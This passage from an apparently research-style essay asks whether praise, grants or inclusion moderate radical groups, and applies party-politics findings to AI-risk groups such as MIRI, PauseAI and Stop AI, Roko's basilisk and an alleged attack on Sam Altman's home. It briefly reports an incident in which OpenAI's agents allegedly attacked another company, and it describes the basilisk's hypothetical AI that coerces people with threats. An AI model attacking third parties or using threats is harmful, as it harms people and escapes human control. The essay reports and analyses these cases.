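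These figures can't show that participation in government caused the change. The data are votes and don't track which individual voters switched. Other possible causes include Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza, which angered many religious nationalists, and the moderates' poor campaign in 2009, though analysts thought their 1999 campaign was bad too. Shelef and Shelef found no significant evidence that communities with more new young voters had moved further towards the radicals. They present the case as proof that inclusion can be followed by radicalisation even in an established democracy, but admit that with only two elections the shift might have been temporary.

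This mechanism means that rewarding a group's moderates may not strengthen them. A visible reward may help them win an argument with colleagues, as Israel's religious schools once did. But it may also make them look as if they have changed sides, and leave the harder position for someone else to take up. The outcome depends on how much the members value the reward and how many of them would rather keep the old demand.

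Shelef and Shelef think including radicals may still be the best option for governments, and cite earlier research that found isolation and demonisation ineffective against extremist parties. But they think the results of inclusion can be reversed, because hardliners who lose one internal contest usually stay around for the next.

### How selection can imitate moderation

Suppose there are 100 radical groups, each scoring 8 on a 0-to-10 scale of extremity. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Half of them are already softening for internal reasons, such as an ageing membership, and will score 6 in five years whatever anyone does. The other half will stay at 8. Mainstream parties prefer partners who seem reasonable, so they admit mostly groups that are already softening.

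| Type of group | Admitted | Excluded | Score now | Score in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already softening | 40 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Not softening | 10 | 40 | 8 | 8 |

In five years the admitted groups will average 6.4, because (40 × 6 + 10 × 8) ÷ 50 = 6.4. The excluded groups will average 7.6. A researcher who compares the two averages will think that inclusion reduced extremity by 1.2 points, although it had no effect. If she could compare the softening groups separately from the rest, she would see that the softening groups ended at 6 and the others at 8, whether or not they were admitted.

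A researcher usually can't tell which groups were about to become more moderate anyway. The best she can do is check how each group was changing before it was admitted, or look for groups that were admitted for reasons unrelated to their views, perhaps because a coalition needed two more seats.

Real parties don't enter government at random. *Parties beyond the pale* uses data on 31 anti-immigration parties in western Europe to show that a party's size and ideology explain much of whether others treat it as a pariah. Mainstream parties are more likely to shun a party they don't need, and even more likely to do so if they can persuade people that its views are unacceptable. *How Do They Get In* (2019) covers 37 radical parties of left and right, and 207 coalitions formed in 22 European countries. Radical parties got into government when they did well in elections and their policies were fairly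 close to those of a prime minister whose own party was weak. Parties whose policies were further away tended to stay out, though this depended partly on their size.

Selection on ideology would make inclusion look more effective than it is. This affects the 2007 comparison more than the 2015 one. If mainstream parties were choosing the milder radicals as partners and inclusion also moderated them, Akkerman and Rooduijn should have found an especially large gap between partners and pariahs. They found none after 2000. Selection on size could make inclusion look less effective than it is, because a party that gets into government through its popularity has less need to compromise and might have softened more if it had been weaker.

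Moderation before admission can also be real. A party may soften because it sees a chance of office, in which case the offer worked even if governing had no further effect. Thomeczek, in *Inclusion-moderation or moderation-inclusion*, argues that researchers have largely overlooked this. He proposes to compare what three parties said publicly around the time they might have gained or regained power. He expects that the Swiss People's Party and Austria's Freedom Party softened when they saw a way back into government, and that the Alternative for Germany, which no other national party would work with, became more radical. These are still predictions. The Freedom Party's concessions in 2000 fit them, but Akkerman and colleagues found that radical right parties generally didn't move towards the mainstream when preparing for office.

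The same confusion could easily arise with AI-risk groups. A foundation that wants a low-risk partner will choose the campaign group that has just dropped its angriest slogans. If the group is still polite two years later, the foundation may credit its grant, even though the group changed before receiving it. If a university had invited Stop AI to speak a month before the group softened its tone in late 2025, the invitation would now look like the cause.

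### Ostracism and individuals

Research on individuals may apply better than research on parties to a lonely student deciding whether to join Stop AI, because she is probably thinking about whether its members are welcoming, while party leaders think about votes and ministries.

Psychologists have found that ostracism makes people more open to extreme groups and ideologies. *Extremism Leads to Ostracism* builds on that result by examining how others respond to someone who has joined such a group. Participants rated how willing they would be to ostracise 40 members of activist groups. The groups varied in whether their causes were prosocial or antisocial and whether their actions were moderate or extreme. Participants were more willing to ostracise members of groups that used extreme actions.

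The researchers were surprised to find that extreme actions made a bigger difference when the cause was prosocial. One possible reason is that people already avoid members of a group with a nasty cause, so the group has less goodwill to lose. If the pattern applies to AI, campaigners who say they are trying to save everyone's life might lose more goodwill by blocking doors than people with an unpopular cause would.

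Together the two findings suggest a loop. Someone who feels excluded becomes more interested in an extreme group and joins it. Her old friends then avoid her because of what the group does, so she depends on it more for company and finds it harder to leave. The 40-person study supports only the part about her friends, and it measured people's stated willingness to avoid someone, which may overstate how often they would actually do so.

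The finding also affects how to interpret a link between isolation and extremism in everyday life. If extreme activists have few friends outside their movement, loneliness may have led them into it, or their activism may have driven friends away. An experiment can separate these explanations by excluding some participants at random. A common method is Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. This exclusion upsets people, but it lasts only minutes and comes from strangers.

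Critics have called MIRI's community a cult for years, which is surely harder to bear than being left out of a ball game. But MIRI's staff are not isolated, because they have colleagues, friends and admirers who agree with them. If exclusion does push people towards extreme groups, the effect should be strongest for someone at the edge of a movement with nowhere else to go. A professor who keeps talking to a student with frightening views about AI may therefore do more good than one who praises a well-known institute.

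An effect of exclusion also doesn't establish that respect has the opposite effect. Praise from an opponent would have to make a person less hostile than she would be if people treated her normally, whereas not making her feel like an outcast only removes a possible cause of harm. To test whether praise does this, researchers could send activists comments on their work from a scientist at an AI company. A randomly chosen half would get accurate credit along with the scientist's criticisms, and the rest would get only the criticisms. Weeks later, the researchers could measure how hostile each activist felt towards the company and what she had done, such as answering the scientist or joining a blockade. A change in what she did would be stronger evidence than a warmer reply to a questionnaire.

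### From office to esteem

The parties in these studies were competing for ministries, budgets and votes, whereas mainstream researchers can usually offer AI-risk groups only esteem. Praise can affect a group only if the group notices it, values it and understands it correctly. A new minister doesn't need to interpret her position to be affected by it, because she immediately has a department to run and can lose it.

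Large rewards rarely changed the radical right's core demands, so a friendly citation probably won't persuade PauseAI to stop asking for a treaty. The comparison isn't exact, and AI-risk groups may be easier to moderate because they have no seats to lose, whereas radical right parties could win elections by staying radical. But AI-risk groups depend on volunteers, donors and readers, who could leave if they felt betrayed, much as the Freedom Party's voters did.

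MIRI's demand for a halt also differs from the radical right's position on immigration, which is largely a statement of what its supporters want. The demand rests on a forecast about what AI will do, and evidence about AI could change that forecast even if the demand stayed just as popular. Research on parties offers little evidence about how people revise forecasts, so it is a poor guide to whether MIRI's beliefs would soften.

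This evidence is more useful on tactics and tone. In Europe, the clearest changes were in parties' behaviour, and they lasted while a party had a continuing role that it could lose. A grant with conditions, a paid post or a regular seat on an advisory panel resembles such a role more than praise does. Campaigners who have to negotiate the wording of a safety standard with engineers may also learn which of their proposals are workable, much as new legislators do.

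The Israeli tweets suggest that any such effect will be uneven. The person on the advisory panel has a reason to speak carefully that the volunteers outside lack. A university that gives PauseAI a regular place at its policy seminar can reasonably expect a representative who has read the papers and keeps to the rules. But the same banners may well appear at the next demonstration, and some of the people holding them may complain about the representative.

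## What happened when olive branches were offered in AI-risk disputes

AI-risk communities and their critics have tried a few truces, grants and joint projects. None was set up as an experiment, but the better-documented ones show what each side offered, what it wanted in return and what people still believed afterwards.

### A critic's truce with MIRI

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who used the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, began as a fan of the institute that became MIRI, and his home page linked to it in 2005. But from 2010 he wrote many hostile posts about the institute and LessWrong. He also kept a page of embarrassing quotations from Yudkowsky, and in one post he attributed narcissistic tendencies to Yudkowsky.

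In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Kruel (2014) told LessWrong's readers that the fight was affecting his health and that he wanted to end it. He offered to put a statement endorsed by MIRI, of any length and almost any content, at the top of any of his posts. He asked for nothing in return, but to accept the offer, MIRI's staff would have had to read old attacks and write replies.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wasn't sure that MIRI wanted to post rebuttals on Kruel's blog. He mostly wished that Kruel would criticise more constructively, as many others did. He called Kruel's criticisms an uneven mix of fairly reasonable points, deliberate straw men and character assassination. He had been reluctant to say even that much, in case Kruel felt misrepresented again and had to defend himself. Some readers advised MIRI not to respond, because an official reply would raise Kruel's status. Another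 reader compared the offer to the apologetic emails he had once received from a stalker, when he only wanted them to stop.

Kruel then deleted the page of quotations and the post about Yudkowsky's personality, and apologised for both. This required no work from MIRI. Muehlhauser thanked him, and later congratulated him on his efforts to break the cycle.

Yudkowsky set out formal terms. He said he respected both a real change of mind and a "hostile ceasefire", and told Kruel what he would do in each case.

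| Kruel's choice | What Kruel would have to do | What Yudkowsky would do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Head his posts with a statement that he wrote them in a dark period, regrets them and now thinks Yudkowsky decent and honest | Start again from scratch, but only once |
| Ceasefire | Delete his site, leave all related discussions and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky | Never mention Kruel, and urge others to do the same |
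| Neither | Nothing | Tell people, if Kruel's name came up, that he was pursuing a one-sided vendetta |

Yudkowsky offered Kruel a choice between a retraction, which required him to change his beliefs, and a ceasefire, which required only silence. Yudkowsky wanted the retraction only if Kruel meant it, but he described how he would talk about Kruel if Kruel refused both, which put some pressure on Kruel to say he meant it. Yudkowsky also urged him to see a therapist. One commenter called the terms a demand for "Stalin-style self-critique".

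Kruel didn't fully accept either option. His site dated from 2001 and also included photography and mathematics, and he estimated that well under 1% of what he had published there concerned Yudkowsky or MIRI. He wouldn't delete all of it, but he removed many more posts, took the names out of others and put an altered version of Yudkowsky's disclaimer on his About page. He also promised to add nothing negative to future discussions, but kept the right to link to MIRI's work and to professional assessments of it. In return, he asked Yudkowsky not to portray him as evil, a deliberate liar or a malicious troll.

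Yudkowsky replied that he had no time to check all this, but would treat it as a possible sign of good faith and not speak ill of Kruel unless he learned that something had gone wrong. He also agreed that the disclaimer only needed to appear on relevant posts. One reader noticed that "AI risk advocates" had replaced MIRI's name in some posts, and thought this was more insidious than the original. Kruel answered that he had deleted anything MIRI might find offensive and left only general posts about AI risk.

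Kruel's tone and tactics changed, but his beliefs apparently didn't. In the same discussion he wrote that he found many of MIRI's beliefs absurd, and that LessWrong got too little criticism for the extraordinary claims people made there. He had made a very similar offer in 2011, so kindness from MIRI can't explain his wish to stop. His health and his dislike of fighting are better explanations. He also said he couldn't delete everything while others' accusations against him remained online, so hostile replies may have delayed the truce.

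The truce had a drawback for MIRI's supporters too. One said that much of Kruel's criticism was unhelpful, but that reading it had suggested improvements, such as publishing more and gaining conventional status. An academic who had been advised not to cite Yudkowsky, partly because of the quotations, was simply glad they were gone.

Kruel, the critic, made nearly all the concessions, and nobody asked MIRI to change its research or its view of AI, so the episode can't show that praise moderates a fringe group. But it does offer some practical lessons about truces. Kruel received thanks for his deletions but only a cautious answer to his offer to host rebuttals. One commenter thought the two sides should have negotiated in private, because people worry more about losing status when others can read every concession.

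### Karnofsky's critique and the grants that followed

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had already faced a more influential critic. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against giving it money in a LessWrong post titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

He thought a powerful AI system would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had tried to give it friendly goals. He also thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which shows its conclusions to people and lets them decide. His other objections were that the institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, did little that would expose its mistakes, and had staff who seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational.

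Karnofsky criticised the institute in a way that made a good response possible, though this was hardly an olive branch. He showed Muehlhauser a draft and published his reply, in which Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints, especially those about past incompetence. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. He said that clearer arguments and a better-run organisation would change his mind, and didn't ask anyone to sound less worried about extinction.

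Four years later, in 2016, Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. In 2017 it awarded another $3.75 million over three years and gave two main reasons. First, a leading machine-learning researcher had very favourably reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then funded more AI safety work elsewhere, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. Further grants in 2019 and 2020 brought the total to more than $14 million.

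| | 2012 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Singularity Institute, known partly for its annual conference | Research institute with full-time technical staff | Nonprofit focused on public warning and policy |
| Research | Few technical papers | Mathematical work on alignment, including logical induction | Mostly policy, including plans for an international halt |
| Public demands | Support research on safe AI | Put more effort into alignment before anyone builds powerful AI | Stop the development of superintelligence worldwide |

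MIRI became more professional before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. In the 2014 discussion of Kruel's offer, a reader who had moved from deep scepticism to moderate approval called MIRI a "productive think tank", with three full-time researchers and a highly competent chief executive. Muehlhauser, the chief executive, objected to the compliment, saying that he had started with no executive experience and made many mistakes, and that he had been learning faster since Matt Fallshaw, who had run several start-ups, joined the board.

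Karnofsky's criticism may have sped up these reforms, but it probably didn't start them. Muehlhauser had taken charge in late 2011, months before the critique appeared, and was already trying to improve the institute. Similarly, radical parties that enter government may already have been moderating.

The grants reflect a change in Karnofsky's views and closer ties between the funder and MIRI, as well as MIRI's improvement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky explained that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously and to think better of people in effective altruism. Muehlhauser had left MIRI in 2015 to work at GiveWell on what became Open Philanthropy.

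Recognition and money didn't moderate MIRI's demands. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most new research private by default, because its leaders feared that publishing might help people build dangerous AI sooner. By the end of 2020, the year of MIRI's largest Open Philanthropy grant, its leaders were pessimistic about their main research programme. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that governments should shut down large AI training runs and, as a last resort, be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two years later he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

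MIRI's leaders became pessimistic while the grants were still arriving, so the end of the grants doesn't explain well why MIRI hardened. But MIRI also received very large cryptocurrency donations in 2021, which made it less dependent on Open Philanthropy. If its leaders had ever been tempted to soften their message to keep a funder happy, they had less reason to after that.

The grants are also a weak test of conditional support, because they were for general expenses and MIRI didn't have to promise moderation. MIRI received substantial money and respect from a major funder and still made more radical demands a few years later, but we can't tell what it would have demanded without the money.

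### Pinker's letter to Scott Alexander

The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026 comes closer to direct praise. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is a prominent sceptic about AI extinction, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, is one of the best-known rationalist bloggers. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) mentions earlier email exchanges that included them both, in which Pinker was more impressed by the language model GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities.

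Pinker's tone had sometimes been harsh. In remarks Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the AI threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, real AI and other fields. He also said the participants shared "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, writing that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Alexander also accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as the claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

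Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He said formal debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, and suggested that any bet should be on a prediction people can check. He apologised for "any inadvertent offence", called Alexander's brilliance enviable and his integrity inspiring, and said they agreed on almost everything. But he denied attacking Alexander personally and stood by his view that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous.

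Pinker made some concessions on substance too. *哈佛大学心理学家*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release products so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and favoured careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander's challenge may have made him readier to say this, but the progress of AI since GPT-3 would have given him good reason to say it anyway.

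In his reply, Alexander acknowledged Pinker's "reasonable and charitable style" and felt a little bad about the hosts who had pestered Pinker to accept the debate. Then he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He wrote that he would answer the arguments out of obligation, but would find it more satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

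They disagreed mainly about intelligence. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems better than others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He thinks it is wrong to treat intelligence as a single quantity that keeps rising until a machine becomes all-knowing. Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, and that later models will be smarter still. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which he says found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a given benchmark. He also compared intelligence to size, arguing that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though objects can be large in some ways and small in others.

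Alexander's evidence supports his claim that AI abilities tend to improve together. It doesn't show whether a very capable system would want to kill anyone or be able to. Pinker could therefore accept that he had underestimated AI without accepting Alexander's estimate of the risk.

In November, Pinker (2026) responded again in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which was much longer and no friendlier. Its first heading was "Really? Really?" He began with the human extinction scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander had co-written, and remarked that the odds Alexander gave for extinction were higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He still called Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire".

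In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) observed that Alexander and Pinker nevertheless both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Alexander's reply had not changed his own politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, he noted that Pinker had responded again, and supported a proposal in California to cap the speed of automated AI research.

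Pinker's praise probably helped him get a detailed reply, although Alexander had been eager to argue from the start. It didn't make Alexander less hostile or, as far as his later writing shows, less worried. This may be because Pinker praised Alexander's general qualities rather than any particular piece of his work on AI, and apologised for causing offence without admitting that he had said anything unfair. Kruel, by contrast, had named the posts he regretted and deleted them. Alexander would have had more reason to believe Pinker if Pinker had named one forecast that Alexander got right and one remark of his own that he wished to withdraw.

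### A joint statement and a conference

Two other critics of *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, found a way to work with its authors. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI 2027* predicts a radical transformation within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research.

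The two groups debated each other several times before they wrote anything together. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", because they expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They also thanked Kapoor and Narayanan for putting so much effort into the debates. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why a middle ground was hard to find and how difficult it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

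In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues restated how far apart they were and then listed what they agreed on, without trying to average the two forecasts. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make a system safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and supported transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that the spread of useful AI through the economy is good, and that nobody should let AI improve itself without outside monitoring.

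Both sides kept their forecasts, and neither had to compliment the other. A legislator can use the list without deciding who is right about superintelligence. Given the list, nobody can fairly say that Kapoor and Narayanan see no need to oversee AI companies, or that *AI 2027* opposes all uses of AI.

This agreement doesn't show that either group moderated, though, because they may have already agreed on most of these policies and only discovered it when they spoke. They had also already shown that they could argue courteously. And *AI 2027* was widely read and had little trouble getting a hearing, so this case may not tell us much about Stop AI.

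The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, brings together a wider range of people. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a few hundred researchers, laboratory executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists, who disagreed about policy in some detail. In one debate, a speaker wanted Congress to pass urgent legislation to control the pace of AI development. His opponent preferred to make companies liable for harm and require all the laboratories to share an insurance pool. Both thought too much regulation could give a government control of a very powerful technology, and too little could give that control to a single company or government.

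Such contact lets people discover what they share. A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory listened to a rival's alignment plan and was disappointed to find it basically the same as his own company's. He said neither company had a reasonable plan beyond the next 14 months.

But Pariser describes a meeting at which people became more worried, if their views changed at all. Most of those he spoke to seemed to accept that AI might start running its own development in 2027. One laboratory leader said that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, had substantially increased his concern about losing control. The incident explains his change of mind better than anything activists said to him at the meeting. One panellist also wanted researchers to "feel bad" about trying to go faster with less oversight, so sharing a venue with laboratory staff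 hadn't persuaded everyone to stop using stigma as a tactic.

The conference is also hard to use as evidence because much of it took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that the rule kept him from giving as many details as he would have liked. Under the rule, an executive can admit a fear without seeing it in the news, and a campaigner can concede a point without angering supporters. But outsiders can't check whether either behaves differently afterwards, and private praise does nothing for a group's public standing.

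### Stop AI and the activists PauseAI wouldn't satisfy

Stop AI seems to have been started by hardliners who left a group they found too restrained. According to Morgan, Guido Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two bonded over the idea of using civil resistance and direct action against AI companies. PauseAI doesn't allow direct action, so they founded Stop AI to pursue it.

Reichstadter would probably have wanted to take direct action against AI companies whatever PauseAI's rules were, so its rule probably influenced where he protested more than whether he did. In April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, he had already gone on a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

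PauseAI might have kept both men by allowing blockades. But it would have shared responsibility for the blockades, and some of the lawmakers who signed its British branch's letter about Google might have refused to sign. It could also have lost members who joined because it obeyed the law. PauseAI avoided these problems, but it had no say over what Stop AI did next.

PauseAI chose its own tactics, and there is no sign that it banned direct action in return for praise or access, so its split with Stop AI does not show that outside recognition produces splinter groups. If a university or government had demanded the ban, Stop AI's founders could have accused PauseAI of selling out, which might have strengthened their complaint.

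Stop AI later had a similar conflict over its softer message under Matthew Hall, whom members elected in autumn 2025. In November, the month of the alleged assault and threats, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated by the change. Shelef and Shelef warned that hardliners who lose an internal contest usually stay around, and Kirchner's case suggests that their anger can be dangerous even in a tiny group.

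Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, before Hall's election, so the new message can't have been the reason. In September he went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Despite losing his place in the group and getting no response from Anthropic, he kept to nonviolent protest. The two founders behaved so differently that we can't use Stop AI's history to estimate how likely a splinter is to turn violent.

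A firm rule also helps the members who stay. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira recalls that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had hinted in PauseAI's public chat that he might take matters into his own hands. Shapira says everyone there clearly told him, "No, that's not what we do." Shapira belongs to PauseAI and has an interest in defending it, and if the accusation is true, the reply didn't stop the attack. But the members could give that answer without first arguing about which kinds of lawbreaking they supported.

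## How the public reputations of AI-risk groups formed

People who know nothing else about PauseAI or LessWrong may well have heard of one of two incidents, each involving very few people. PauseAI's members told a man in their chat that they were nonviolent, but reporters still asked them about him after the attack on Altman's home. In 2010, a LessWrong user posted a strange argument about a vengeful AI, Yudkowsky banned everyone from discussing it, and outsiders have brought it up ever since. Neither incident is good evidence about anyone's research.

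### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a powerful, benevolent future AI. Since it could prevent a great many deaths, it would want people to have built it as soon as possible. It might therefore punish anyone who had known about existential risk but hadn't given all their spare income to the cause, because fear of punishment would have made them give more. Roko thought it would be especially likely to punish people who had come across this argument. Other users later called the argument a basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading it would supposedly put you in danger.

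Punishing people afterwards can't change what they did, so the threat seems pointless. Roko addressed this problem by using a theory of Yudkowsky's about how rational agents should make decisions. LessWrong's entry on the episode explains the theory with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both refuse, they get $1 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, so standard theory advises both to refuse, which leaves them with $1 each.

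Now suppose you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. Your copy will do whatever you do, so you will get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is clearly better. Two players who know they both follow Yudkowsky's theory can cooperate in the same way, even if they live at different times. Roko suggested that an AI could use this kind of link to threaten people who lived before it.

Most of the users who replied rejected the argument, objecting that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by spending resources on punishment. Yudkowsky has added that the AI would do better if people believed its threat and it never carried it out, and that nobody knows enough about a future AI's reasoning to rule out such a bluff. He has also argued that a sensible person would ignore blackmail on principle, which leaves a blackmailer no reason to try it.

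Yudkowsky reacted much less calmly in July 2010. He called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, and deleted the post and the discussion under it. RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that debunks pseudoscience, reports in *Roko's basilisk* that he did this within four hours and that his ban on the subject lasted more than five years. One user protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a post disappeared, but Yudkowsky didn't give way. Roko left the site and later wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

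### How the story spread

A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor added the basilisk to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that Yudkowsky was deleting the idea to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. LessWrong users who disagreed couldn't say so on their own site, and for several years RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the online magazine Slate ran an article by David Auerbach called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By October 2021 LessWrong had a thread about a Wikipedia passage that connected the basilisk with "nervous breakdowns".

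Writers copied each other's mistakes. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post that defends the forum, traces one of them. RationalWiki said that people used the basilisk to drum up support, or even donations, for AI projects, but gave no example. Other sites repeated the claim, and Business Insider said the moral was to help the robots or die. Roko had concluded nearly the opposite, that if a benevolent AI might threaten people like this, nobody should build one of that design. When another user remarked that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob".

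Both versions start from the claim that if people build this AI, it will punish those who didn't help. A frightened reader might conclude that they should help, while Roko concluded that people should build something else. RationalWiki's mistake is understandable, though, because Roko's post also offered donors a way to escape punishment. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit any winnings to AI research. Roko assumed that every possible result of the draw happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the buyer would win. When someone asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

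RationalWiki's editors have since corrected much of their account. In a 2021 copy of the article, they acknowledge that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky believes the basilisk is true, and that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in one of Yudkowsky's proposals. Anyone who read only the early version, or an article based on it, would have missed the correction.

### The ban as evidence

Critics of LessWrong find the ban more revealing than the argument. RationalWiki's editors note that users often posted far-fetched extensions of the site's ideas, almost all of which other users voted down and ignored. Roko's post, however, made Yudkowsky, the site's founder, furious. One reason he gave for the ban was that imagining superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. Another, in his deletion notice, was that the post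 had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that someone at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about such an AI. These reactions suggest that not everyone at LessWrong dismissed the argument as nonsense.

The critics add that the forum's main contributors accept nearly all of the basilisk's premises, though they reject its conclusion. One premise is that a perfect simulation of you would be you, so you should dread its punishment as much as your own. Auerbach was less worried by the basilisk than by people who think they have risen above conventional morality. The ban also supports a complaint about how the forum was run, since a site devoted to open argument let one man close a topic for years.

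Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some other version of the idea might work. He thought nobody stood to gain from reading about it, so the decent thing was to keep it off the site. He admitted that he had been foolish to yell and should have made clear that he disagreed with Roko. RationalWiki quotes him as calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

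This account came later, from the person with the most to lose, but his 2010 comment supports some of it. He wrote there that the obvious policy was to ignore blackmail, and he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try the dangerous kind of thinking knew enough to do it. The comment also supports the critics, because he clearly believed that some thoughts of this kind could be dangerous. He still allowed for that in 2014, when he was reluctant to explain one of the argument's flaws in case a reader found a way to repair it.

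Deleting the post is evidence of what worried Yudkowsky, so the critics have a stronger case about him than about everyone else. According to LessWrong's entry, outside writers had offered no other evidence that its users took the basilisk seriously. The entry quotes a user called Gwern, who said that "only a few" seemed to take it very seriously. RationalWiki maintains that some people suffered serious distress even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. Both statements can be true, but neither includes a count of the people involved.

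Both sides agree that the ban made the basilisk famous, an example of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. One commenter on *A few misconceptions* suspected that Yudkowsky had planned this to promote his site. Others replied that he had lost his temper and that the publicity did LessWrong no good. Another commenter doubted that censorship usually fails, since nobody hears about the cases in which it works. As an example, the commenter said that a Reddit forum had automatically removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. One famous failure is not enough to show how often bans backfire, but once this secret was out, the ban did extra damage by keeping the people who knew most about the episode from correcting the record.

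### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was hurt. AP reported that in May he pleaded not guilty in a California court to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

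On 8 July a judge set the suspect's preliminary hearing for 19 August, when a court will consider whether the evidence justifies a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. She had earlier called the case a "property crime, at best", while the district attorney called it a targeted attack, according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026). Police also suspected that he might have had help, and in June they were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

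If the allegations are true, the suspect shared the fear that drives PauseAI and MIRI. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that officials say he was carrying a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction". He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord over two years, about one every three weeks. Goldman reported that he wrote there in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes him as calling the path of AI "a race to the grave", though it mixes messages from PauseAI's server with things he wrote elsewhere.

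PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that none of the suspect's messages explicitly called for violence, and that its moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. It said he had held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. His contact with Stop AI was briefer. According to that group, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum several months before the attack.

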